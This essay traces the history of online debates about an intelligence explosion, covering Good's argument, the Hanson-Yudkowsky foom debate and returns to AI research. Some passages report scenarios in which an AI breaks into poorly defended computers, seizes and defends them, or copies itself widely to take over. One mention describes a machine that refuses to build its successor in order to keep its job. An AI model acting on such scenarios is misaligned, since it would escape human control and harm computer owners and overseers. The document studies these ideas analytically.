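# How technical online communities argued about an intelligence explosion, 2008 to 2026

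## What an intelligence explosion is, and where people argued about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves AI so fast that its capability far exceeds the human level. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, but academics mostly ignored it for a long time. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that the discussion had largely taken place in popular books, in workshops and on internet forums, where programmers, economists and hobbyists could answer one another directly. By 2026 the question had become practical for the *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that these companies talk more and more about having an AI system design and build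 its own successor.

### Good's argument

The name comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good himself had sketched the mechanism in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The version that everyone quotes is a single paragraph of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper mostly about how a brain might store meaning. The argument goes like this:

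1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good left the repetition in the last step implicit, as Ord points out. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers often leave out this condition. Chalmers ends the quotation just before it, and so does the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity"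 for these ideas, kept the condition in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*.

The paper also contains a claim about how short the step is from a human-level machine to one far beyond. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then a machine at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation for this. He also thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which was wrong, though the four steps do not depend on a date. His guess about the design has aged better: a very large artificial neural net, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement. (He also suggested linking the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters.)

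Chalmers rewrote the paragraph as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Almost every later dispute is over one of these premises.

One premise of the argument is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, but making better AI also takes experiments, which need computer chips. Some critics therefore argue that there is a *compute bottleneck*, meaning that limited computing power for experiments caps progress, however many AI researchers there are. Other critics doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument can drop the word and use any ability that helps to produce more of itself, which programming might be. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can write a better one in turn, then programming ability explodes, along with whatever other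 abilities correlate with it. Which abilities correlate is a further question, though Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science does than that the ability to be happy does.

The argument also assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising one to challenge. A system could be more intelligent than its makers but no better at engineering. Economists raise a related objection, that new technology comes from a whole economy of firms and tools rather than a single mind.

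An intelligence explosion also requires the gains to keep coming. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. But if a 10 percent gain leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, as in an example from Chalmers, the total gain levels off at about 21 percent. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. Much of the recent argument is about *returns to research*, written *r*, a number meant to show which case is realistic. It is how many times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI does the research and *r* stays above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last. That would allow a *software intelligence explosion*, driven by better algorithms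 alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

Some people take the *outside view* instead of arguing premise by premise. They forecast from the record of similar past cases rather than from a model of how this case works. They note that past inventions also sped up further invention, but did not cause explosive economic growth within a month. Their opponents dispute whether those cases are similar enough.

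Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, deliberate prevention, or unwillingness. Good had already come across an example of unwillingness in a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this problem could be overcome, since the machine could keep its job and improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

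### Three claims that ran together

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is AI contributing to the making of better AI, whether by changing itself or by building successors. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all the work, where AI only multiplies the speed of progress, and where the gains quickly fizzle out. A person can therefore believe in RSI without believing in an intelligence explosion, and much of the online argument came from people losing track of this. The debate involves three separate claims.

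One claim is that AI will help to build AI. AI has done this for some time. Ord's examples include neural networks that in 2016 found better methods for training neural networks, and an algorithm for multiplying matrices that an AI designed in 2022.

Another claim is that AI's help will speed up progress. This needs more evidence, because help with one part of a job may do little for the whole. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, progress would only double in speed.

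The claim that the speed-up will run away is stronger again. Ord sets out the usual way of modelling it. Let *A* be the capability of AI, and let its rate of growth be proportional to *A* raised to some power *p*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time, say a year. If *p* is 0, growth is linear, and the doublings take one year, then two, then four. If *p* is 2, they take a year, then six months, then three, and the curve goes to infinity within two years. Any *p* above 1 also gives a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. They expect the formula to stop fitting at some point, and the question is how far capability will have climbed by then.

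Someone who shows that an AI wrote part of its successor's code has shown only the first of these three things. AI may still be useful for AI research even if a sceptic finds no runaway growth.

The word "singularity" made the confusion worse. A LessWrong post, *FAI FAQ draft*, separates the intelligence explosion from two other ideas that share the name: that the future becomes impossible to predict once machines are smarter than people, and that technological change in general keeps accelerating. Chalmers also distinguishes the speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster but need not become any cleverer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, gave a version of it in 1996. In his version, computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs match humans and do that work, their speed doubles after two years. The faster machines then need only one year for the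 next doubling, then six months, and so on.

People who accept the idea of an intelligence explosion still disagree about how it would unfold. The *takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A *foom*, or hard takeoff, takes days to months and happens inside one project. Early on, people pictured it starting from a *seed AI*, a single program, written by a small team, that rewrites its own code. According to MIRI, such a program could learn to become more capable without first having human-level general intelligence. In a *continuous takeoff*, there is no sudden jump, and weaker AI transforms the economy first. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, but some people took "continuous" to mean "slow" and misunderstood those who used the word for years.

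### Where people argued

Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. Its members were transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to get past human limits, and they included Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An archive of about eight years holds 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. *LIST: Singularitarians*, a 1999 announcement of a breakaway list, repeated complaints that there was too little talk of what to do now, that too many posts were poor, and that nobody talking had the resources to act. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed in February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. It was for people who already knew the basics, and Yudkowsky told members in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*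 that advanced topics were usually preferred to rehashing them.

Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main author, and the two debated foom there in late 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, which started with his old posts. The readers and writers who gathered around these and related blogs are the *rationalist community*. The community was small compared with its later influence. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives a peak of just over 15,000 page views a day. The site was busiest from 2011 to 2013, then declined until some people declared it dead, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*. A new team relaunched it in late 2017, and activity recovered, according to the EA Forum, a related site for people who use calculation to decide how to do good.

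The other venues were bigger and also covered other subjects. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, opened Hacker News in 2007 for programmers and company founders. On Reddit, r/singularity (2008) attracted enthusiasts, while r/MachineLearning (2009) attracted students and working researchers. Each had millions of members by 2025, but joining takes one click, so membership is a weak measure of participation. Many AI researchers announced their papers and argued about them on Twitter, which opened in 2006 and became X in 2023. Substack, a newsletter service launched in 2017, made long posts popular again. Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex had attracted many of LessWrong's readers after 2013, moved there in 2021.

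### What the formats did to the argument

On LessWrong, readers could raise precise objections to a long post, each with its own branch of replies. Under the FAQ draft, one reader asked how anyone knew that making a mind more intelligent does not get exponentially harder, and added that this worry had mostly been answered in the 2008 debate. Another wrote that humans had not designed computers on their own for decades. On this view, people and machines improve together while the human share slowly shrinks, so growth follows a different curve than if machines reach human level and suddenly take off. Good had also expected a period of close partnership between people and machines first. A third reader noticed that the draft credited Vinge with a comparison to black holes that his 1993 article does not contain. Someone else objected to the demand for counterarguments, since an FAQ exists to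 explain. This kind of discussion is slow and pedantic, but it catches mistakes. It also favours people with time to read the earlier threads.

The new site added voting. In February 2009 Yudkowsky wrote that he was waiting to see how threading and voting would affect the tone of the comments. Votes helped readers quickly sort good replies from bad, but some users used them to attack others. Timelines Wiki records bans in 2014 and 2015 for mass or retaliatory downvoting, and in December 2016 the site switched off downvotes for a time. Hacker News and Reddit also rank comments by votes, but discussions there drop out of view within a day or two, so the same objection to an intelligence explosion can be the top comment again a month later, among readers who never saw the reply.

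Twitter limited posts to 140 characters, then raised the limit to 280 in 2017. When people repost a remark, strangers see it without the conversation it came from. This suits a blunt dismissal or prophecy much better than a premise with several qualifications.

On a personal blog, critics reply in the comments below the author's post. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the story of each AI building a smarter one a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because people who tell it can avoid explaining how to build the first machine capable of doing so. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but the objection only addresses whether the loop can start, not what happens if it does. One commenter, a safety researcher who also doubted that language models lead to superintelligence, wrote two replies that together are longer than the post. He also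 argued that Newport had misunderstood a remark by Yudkowsky. People who read only the newsletter would not have seen this exchange.

### What the archives can show

Old threads are good evidence of who made an argument, when, and what reply it got, but the record is incomplete. A reader who found that the Extropians archive blocked search engines made a public copy, according to a comment under Muehlhauser's timeline, but could not work out whether the posts from before 1998 were meant to be private. Most of the links in those messages are dead. LessWrong's own history puts the start of SL4 at around 2001, a year later than Muehlhauser's timeline does.

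The threads are much weaker evidence of what people in general believed. A vote total reflects only the readers of one site who had accounts and chose to vote, and sometimes it is skewed by one angry user targeting particular people. Well-known authors are an even worse sample, because they are known partly for their strong views. Even surveys of researchers depend on who is asked. MIRI's FAQ cites a poll at a 2009 conference on general AI in which the median estimate was a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2045, assuming massive new funding. In another poll it cites, 41 percent of those at a 2006 conference said that machines would never reach the human level.

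Activity is also a poor measure of interest. The Extropians list carried 24 messages from 21 people in one stretch of 1994, according to Wilson (1994), *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, while the later archive averages more than 40 messages a day. Many of the core members who stopped posting on LessWrong around 2013 had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and kept talking in person, or had started their own blogs. In the archive they look the same as people who had changed their minds or lost interest. A programmer who read the 2008 debate, thought it was silly and posted nothing would not appear in the record.

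## The case for a sudden explosion inside one project

The series of machines in Good's argument, each designing a better one, could take a century or an afternoon, and it could involve the whole economy or a single room of computers. In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky argued for the fast and local version, called "foom", in a long run of posts on Overcoming Bias. By fast he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", a definition that *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a later sceptical essay, quotes and disputes. Hanson argued against him, expecting growth to be gradual and widely shared.

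### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky began by asking what had caused past jumps. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November, he used "cascade" to mean a series of improvements in which each makes the next possible. Farming led to a cascade that sped up history without requiring anyone to become cleverer. A hundred times as many people probably did not produce a hundred times as many ideas, but farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, so they needed records of debts, which led to writing. Surplus food also let a few people spend their lives on one subject.

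A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step, with each output becoming the next input. Reinvested interest and nuclear chain reactions are examples.

An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Yudkowsky contrasted this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until they can handle nearly every case they meet and no longer need addition in general. He thought natural selection works in this piecemeal way, while people can grasp many cases at once. But an insight can't be repeated for further gains, so redoing Newton's work would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

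People invented farming, calculus and computers with much the same brains, which they could not rewire. Yudkowsky used "recursion" to mean that the improver improves too, so an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with is also better at the next rewrite. (Ord traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky.) The fifth item on Yudkowsky's list was "magic", meaning improvements that only a smarter mind would think of. Such improvements are plausible, but nobody can check in advance whether they exist.

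A program can improve itself and soon stop improving. An optimising compiler, for example, turns other programs into fast machine code. If a programmer runs one on itself, it gets faster, but no better at finding optimisations. Even if the extra speed let it find a few more, Yudkowsky reckoned, a 20 percent gain would grow to 24 percent, then 24.8, and level off at 25.

EURISKO, a program written by Douglas Lenat, came closer. By the 1980s it was designing circuits, as well as fleets for the war game Traveller, where it became champion without having played a human before. It worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules for rewriting rules. But its self-improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, and Lenat, who had been helping by hand, could not get it any further. Yudkowsky concluded that EURISKO had recursion but lacked insight.

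### The chain reaction

His best-known illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of further splittings each splitting causes. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. After adding layer 57, his team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the radiation rose and levelled off. After a final pull of twelve inches, *k* was 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. If *k* had been 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

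For AI, let *k* be the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. Suppose that programmers make 100 improvements to an AI, and it takes over from there. If *k* is 0.9, these lead to 90 more, then 81, then 73. If *k* is 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, then 133. The running totals are:

| Rounds after the first 100 improvements | Total if *k* = 0.9 | Total if *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
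| 10 | 686 | 1,853 |
| 50 | 995 | about 128,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 15 million |

After ten rounds, the projects differ by less than a factor of three, and an outsider might think that one team is mediocre and the other is good. After a hundred rounds, one project has stopped making progress and the other is 15,000 times further along. A small change in the AI, or in the computing power behind it, could determine whether a project stalls or keeps advancing.

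The table leaves out how long a round takes. Yudkowsky returned to this in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor were released late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them, so their delay limited how fast it could grow. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before its next improvement is like Fermi's reactor, while one that only has to edit its code or rent more computers is like the faster, hypothetical reactor.

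Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because neutrons are all alike, while a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He hoped only that self-improvement would look regular enough on a large scale to have an average *k*.

### Flatline or explosion

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, from 5 December, uses bonds to explain what recursion does to growth. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings only once, so his total earnings still grow linearly. If he puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests four-fifths of the interest, his savings grow exponentially. Yudkowsky wrote this as d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which is the exponential case of Ord's growth formula.

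Yudkowsky then asked what would happen to a curve that was already exponential. Engineers whose brains ran at a constant speed were doubling computing power about every eighteen months. If the engineers were themselves software running on the newest chips, the result would be the speed explosion he had described in 1996. By 2008 he considered that scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them smarter, but he used it to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. The strength of a loop can be tested by giving the improvers something better from outside and seeing how much faster they get. He guessed that computers from ten years in the future would save engineers at the chipmaker Intel perhaps one month in eighteen. Engineers running on chips six doublings ahead would work 64 times as fast.

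(A commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips on the computers of 1998, because the simulations would be too large. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and lose little time. Neither of them worked at Intel.)

He concluded that a process applied to itself should either die out or explode. Growth at a pace people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called a keyhole. A reader asked how he could decline to put numbers on a takeoff and still rule out a gentle one. He replied that predicting an asteroid's exact path is much harder than estimating how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. Possible takeoff speeds, he argued, span many orders of magnitude, and only a small part of that range is comfortable for humans.

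The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a closed loop to an explosion. A bond with its interest reinvested is also a closed loop, but at 4 percent a year it doubles about every 17 years and neither flatlines nor explodes. Another reader made the same point about the equation, noting that *m* can have any value and that no special value separates slow from fast. To get an explosion, Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise, that a better AI finds its next proportional gain sooner than the last. That may be true, but it does not follow from the loop being closed.

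He did not expect the loop to be strong from the start. To take over its own development, the AI would need not only to edit its source code but also to understand the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He expected a sudden jump at that point, probably when the AI was close to human level in general. One reader thought this undercut the idea of a foom without warning, since people might watch an AI work towards that level for years or decades.

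### Why Engelbart's tools did not run away

Yudkowsky also had to explain why earlier loops of self-improvement had not exploded, and why a small team with an AI should do any better. Hanson had raised the problem in three posts that open *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the book version of the exchange. He imagined a company called UberTool that improves its tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps everything secret until it can take over most industries. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

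Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The loop's strength depended on how much the mouse helped people invent the next tool, not on how much more productive it made office workers. He estimated that a computer gave people an advantage of about 10 percent on some kinds of problem, and people still had to do most of the work, so *k* was below 1. He wrote that "we would have had a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

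Hanson thought 10 percent was far too low, and he also complained about the word "recursive". If it means a loop in which improvements help further improvements, Engelbart had one, but if it means growth that speeds up, nobody knew yet whether self-improving AI would be recursive. The complaint is fair. Yudkowsky's account of Engelbart is believable, but he inferred that the loop was weak from its failure, and he had no way to measure a loop's strength beforehand.

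### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence that the returns would be large came from human evolution. Hominid brains grew roughly fivefold over about five million years. Human brains are now around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans can do vastly more. Natural selection produced these changes through random mutations, without foresight and with roughly the same method throughout. He argued that progress should have slowed if better brains had become much harder to find, but the fossils and tools suggest that it held steady or sped up. If natural selection could make steady gains this way, a designer that gets better at designing should do far better.

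The 2013 report adds an argument based on the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with fewer neurons, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor smaller brains, which use less energy. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. To show how slow natural selection was, Yudkowsky calculated that a gene with a 3 percent advantage needs about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million.

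This counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Yudkowsky acknowledged that humans are a single case. Selection may also have concentrated more and more on brains, which would hide diminishing returns. He argued that it could not hide very steep ones, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread at all. The fossil record also stops at the human level, so it cannot show whether the difficulty rises sharply just beyond that point, though Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should.

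### Why one project would pull ahead

Even if AI improved quickly, the gains could be shared among many projects. Countries copy each other's discoveries, which is why China, which was catching up, was growing at about 8 percent a year while Australia, already rich, grew at 3 percent. Chimpanzees could not copy human genes, so they fell further behind. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like species than countries, because their designs would differ so much that one project could hardly use another's improvements, and because the leaders would have reasons to keep secrets. If the returns were large enough, even a seven-day lead might grow too large for anyone to close.

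He also thought that an AI could find large resources already within its reach. In a post of 2 December 2008, he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its current plans would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet, or earns money and rents more computers. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made it only ten times faster, each later improvement would also run on all of that hardware, which might push *k* above 1. He also didn't think that many ordinary minds could easily match one very good one, since nobody would swap a human researcher for four chimpanzees.

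By 2013, Yudkowsky was less sure that an explosion would happen inside one project. Chess programmers had begun to publish their code, and chess programs had improved faster as a result. He still thought a local explosion more likely, but he no longer found a shared one "completely unthinkable".

### What his readers objected

One early commenter used the Fermi story against Yudkowsky, arguing that Fermi had a precise theory and predicted the layer at which the pile would go critical. In this debate, the commenter said, Hanson claimed to have an established theory, and Yudkowsky warned that something might upset it without showing where it was wrong. Others replied that Hanson had only a rough line through a few historical events. But Yudkowsky had no calculation comparable to Fermi's.

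Another reader, commenting in December 2008, thought that Yudkowsky was picturing a mind "written in the code". The reader argued that a real AI would probably have a fairly small program, already well optimised by humans, and would store nearly everything it knew in a vast number of learned connections and coefficients. It could tidy up the program, but it might understand its own network no better than people understand their brains. It would also have to test its ideas against the world, because reading the internet would only teach it what people already knew. This description fits the large neural networks of the following decade much better than the seed AI does. The reader conceded, however, that such an AI could still build a better successor, and someone else replied that there is nothing magic about the word "self". The objection therefore makes it less likely that a program will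 rapidly edit itself, but it does not rule out the broader kind of recursive self-improvement.

The most thorough reply from a reader came more than four years later. *Why AI may not foom*, posted on LessWrong in March 2013, begins with a question of timing that the chain-reaction model leaves open. Neutrons take a fraction of a second to cause the next splitting, but nobody knows the equivalent for ideas. The post then sorts possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. Growth is steady only if each tier takes about twice as much work as the one before. It slows down if the work more than doubles and speeds up if the work less than doubles. Researchers later put this question in terms of *r*, where steady growth corresponds to an *r* of 1.

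Bottlenecks are another part of the case. If a programmer spends 5 percent of the day looking through code, even a perfect tool for that task yields a gain of only about 5 percent. If intelligence consists of many different parts, an AI has to improve nearly all of them to become much smarter. Compilers are a discouraging precedent, since three decades of research up to 2001 made typical programs only 3.3 to 8.1 times faster, according to figures in the post.

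*Why AI may not foom* also estimates how quickly an AI would improve itself. Suppose an AI matches all the world's AI researchers together in 2080, after 80 years of their work. Each year it adds one year's worth of progress to the previous 80, so its software improves by a little over 1 percent a year and takes about 58 years to double. (The arithmetic comes out closer to 55.) Human researchers have not caused an explosion, so an AI that merely equals them should not cause one immediately. But the estimate holds the hardware fixed, and the post treats extra hardware as the real danger because an AI with four times the computers could be four times as smart, earn more money, and buy still more computers. It recommends keeping the first such AI away from additional computers.

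One commenter argued that efficiency has a ceiling, so a program that is already 25 percent efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Better hardware might not help much either, because for some problems the work grows exponentially with size. In the worst case, doubling the power of a computer that can plan the shortest route through 1,000 cities lets it handle only 1,001. Others answered that the faster computer would still solve the old problems in half the time, and that good approximations are often enough. Commenters also argued over whether an AI equal to a hundred people would be dangerous. A hundred people are not going to take over the world, but a hundred that share the same goals and can copy themselves onto every computer they reach might.

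### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was Yudkowsky's attempt to turn all this into a question for economists. If an AI spends its intelligence on getting more intelligence, through better algorithms, faster computers or more of them, how much does it get back? He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and described three cases:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. Millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and life goes on much as before.
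- **Combustion (*k* just above 1).** AI gradually takes over the world's mental work, and the economy grows faster and faster, but no single AI contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with no long waits).** One AI improves its code and acquires existing computers until it is smart enough to invent much better technology of its own.

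He still favoured the explosion hypothesis, and thought an explosion could begin well before AI reached the level of Good's machine, which surpasses every human at everything. To start one, an AI would need to be much better than an optimising compiler, but it probably wouldn't need to be as good as a very fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann.

To get beyond opinion, Yudkowsky proposed that someone write each side's position as a set of growth curves, state which curves the historical record rules out, put the remaining curves into a common model, and calculate what they predict. He did not do this himself. He thought the project might be as large as a doctoral thesis and would still answer only a few crude yes-or-no questions. In *New report*, his announcement on LessWrong, he said he hoped economists would take up the open problems.

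So the report contains no estimate of *k* for any real AI system. It leaves out how much a thousandfold increase in computing power is worth compared with smarter researchers, and what an AI looks like just before it takes off. Yudkowsky also wanted to know how steep the curve would be near the human level, because that determines whether anyone would have time to react, but he had only informal arguments about this too.

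## The case for gradual, widely shared growth

Hanson agreed with much of Yudkowsky's picture. In a post of 18 November 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that they both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how likely one scenario was, in which a single hand-coded AI goes "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of that below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

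Hanson based this view on economics. Researchers who study growth ask where innovations come from, how they spread, and which of them make a whole economy grow faster. He thought their answers applied to machine minds too.

### UberTool

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, as a test for investors. Some tools help people improve other tools, which can in turn help improve the first. Occasionally a group of tools starts what he called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

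Hanson then imagined UberTool's founders sending a venture capitalist their business plan. They expect their own storm to last until they can dominate most industries, and they will sell at most a few minor patents before then. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify the investment. He asked what it would take to convince anyone that the chance was even that high.

Engelbart's team was the closest real case to UberTool, and Hanson did not think it had failed for lack of a big idea. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, he wrote in *Friendly Teams* (2008), and these usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use them. A company that hides its tools cuts itself off from that community. On this reasoning, UberTool would do better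 to sell its tools, learn from its customers, and buy whatever other firms make better. It might get rich, but so would its suppliers and customers, and it would not take over the world.

In *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later LessWrong thread, a reader explained that UberTool fails because the company spends far too much on productivity and too little on growth, and is too small to do all the research it needs. The reader thought an AI might avoid these problems, because it could also grow by taking over computers on the internet and would have no humans in the loop.

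Yudkowsky blamed Engelbart's failure on a weak feedback loop. He replied that UberTool's invention would have to rank with animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming set too low a standard. If a founder could make such a claim without exaggerating, he saw no reason to expect a smaller effect. He would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in the company's plan would not behave like an ordinary company.

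UberTool is a good argument against expecting much from a closed loop of tools. It is less clear that the argument applies to an AI, which might supply the thousands of small insights itself.

### How far ahead a leader can get

Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when each win makes the next one easier. They are smaller when firms need parts from one another, follow shared standards, or can find out what their rivals are doing.

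Yudkowsky accepted every item and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work and whether the leader can keep others out. For example, anyone can copy a good design unless a patent prevents it, but an AI that has seized the poorly defended computers on the internet can defend them against other AIs. The two largely agreed about which factors mattered but disagreed about how AI would rate on them. Hanson was not convinced that AIs had more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

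Hanson thought history supported him. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, and humans left the other apes far behind, but the first farmers and the first industrialists had much smaller leads. Hanson explained the difference by how easily innovations leaked. Chimpanzees could not pick up the innovations that made humans successful, while people could see what a neighbour was growing or hire someone who had worked in the factory. He expected AI projects staffed by humans to leak in the same way. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to differ from one another as much as species do, in which case innovations would not spread easily between them and one project could gain a large lead.

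### Content, architecture and the wrong graph

This stemmed from a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly accumulated content, meaning many facts, skills and special-purpose tools. He liked Cyc, Lenat's project after EURISKO, in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky put more weight on architecture, the design of the part that does the thinking and learning. Hanson objected that a mind able to rewrite its own design would not necessarily know how to improve it.

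Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's view against history. If redesigning the improver matters most, growth should have sped up most when that happened. The fossil record shows five dramatic events, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Hanson thought perhaps two of them, the arrival of cells and of sex, were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The beginning of human culture hardly stands out beside them. In the economic record, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky's theory implied that the arrival of humans should have raised them far more than the other two.

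Hanson also did not think that writing and science, Yudkowsky's examples of inventions that improved human thinking, had caused the later jumps. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve harvests. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

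Yudkowsky replied that farming had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. He thought it mattered because it fed many more people, and therefore many more minds, and because the surplus supported the cities where people invented writing. His main complaint was that Hanson was "drawing the wrong graph". Hanson plotted world output against time, while Yudkowsky wanted to plot it against the amount of intelligence producing it. The two graphs look much alike for human history because brains have changed so little since the first farmers, but they would diverge once an AI began to improve itself. Yudkowsky could believe that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might cut the doubling time of the world economy to about seven years, but not that the next big innovation would bring the same doubling time whether it was a drug or a superintelligence.

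The reply is strong in principle but hard to apply because nobody had measured the quantity on Yudkowsky's horizontal axis. Hanson had rough figures for his, but he saw a chance of between one in four and one in two that the historical pattern would not continue.

They also argued about whether the past could be a guide. Hanson used a hammer to show that the properties that matter depend on the question. Weight and volume matter if you want to carry it in a tool kit, while length and conductivity matter if you are deciding whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. He argued that a comparison is useful or useless for a purpose, rather than deep or shallow in itself, and that thousands of researchers had spent decades checking that the concepts of growth economics were useful. Yudkowsky answered that you can predict hemlock will kill Socrates either because it killed other people or because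 you know what it does to nerves and muscles. He argued that only the second method works for something that has never happened. He said that to put farming and self-improving AI in one category was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

### A rival forecast that was also very fast

Hanson expected the first machine minds to be copies of people. A *whole brain emulation* is a computer model of one person's brain, based on a scan so detailed that the model thinks and talks as that person would. He estimated from technological trends that emulations were two to six decades away. Most veteran AI researchers seemed to think hand-coded AI would take many decades, so he guessed that emulations would come first.

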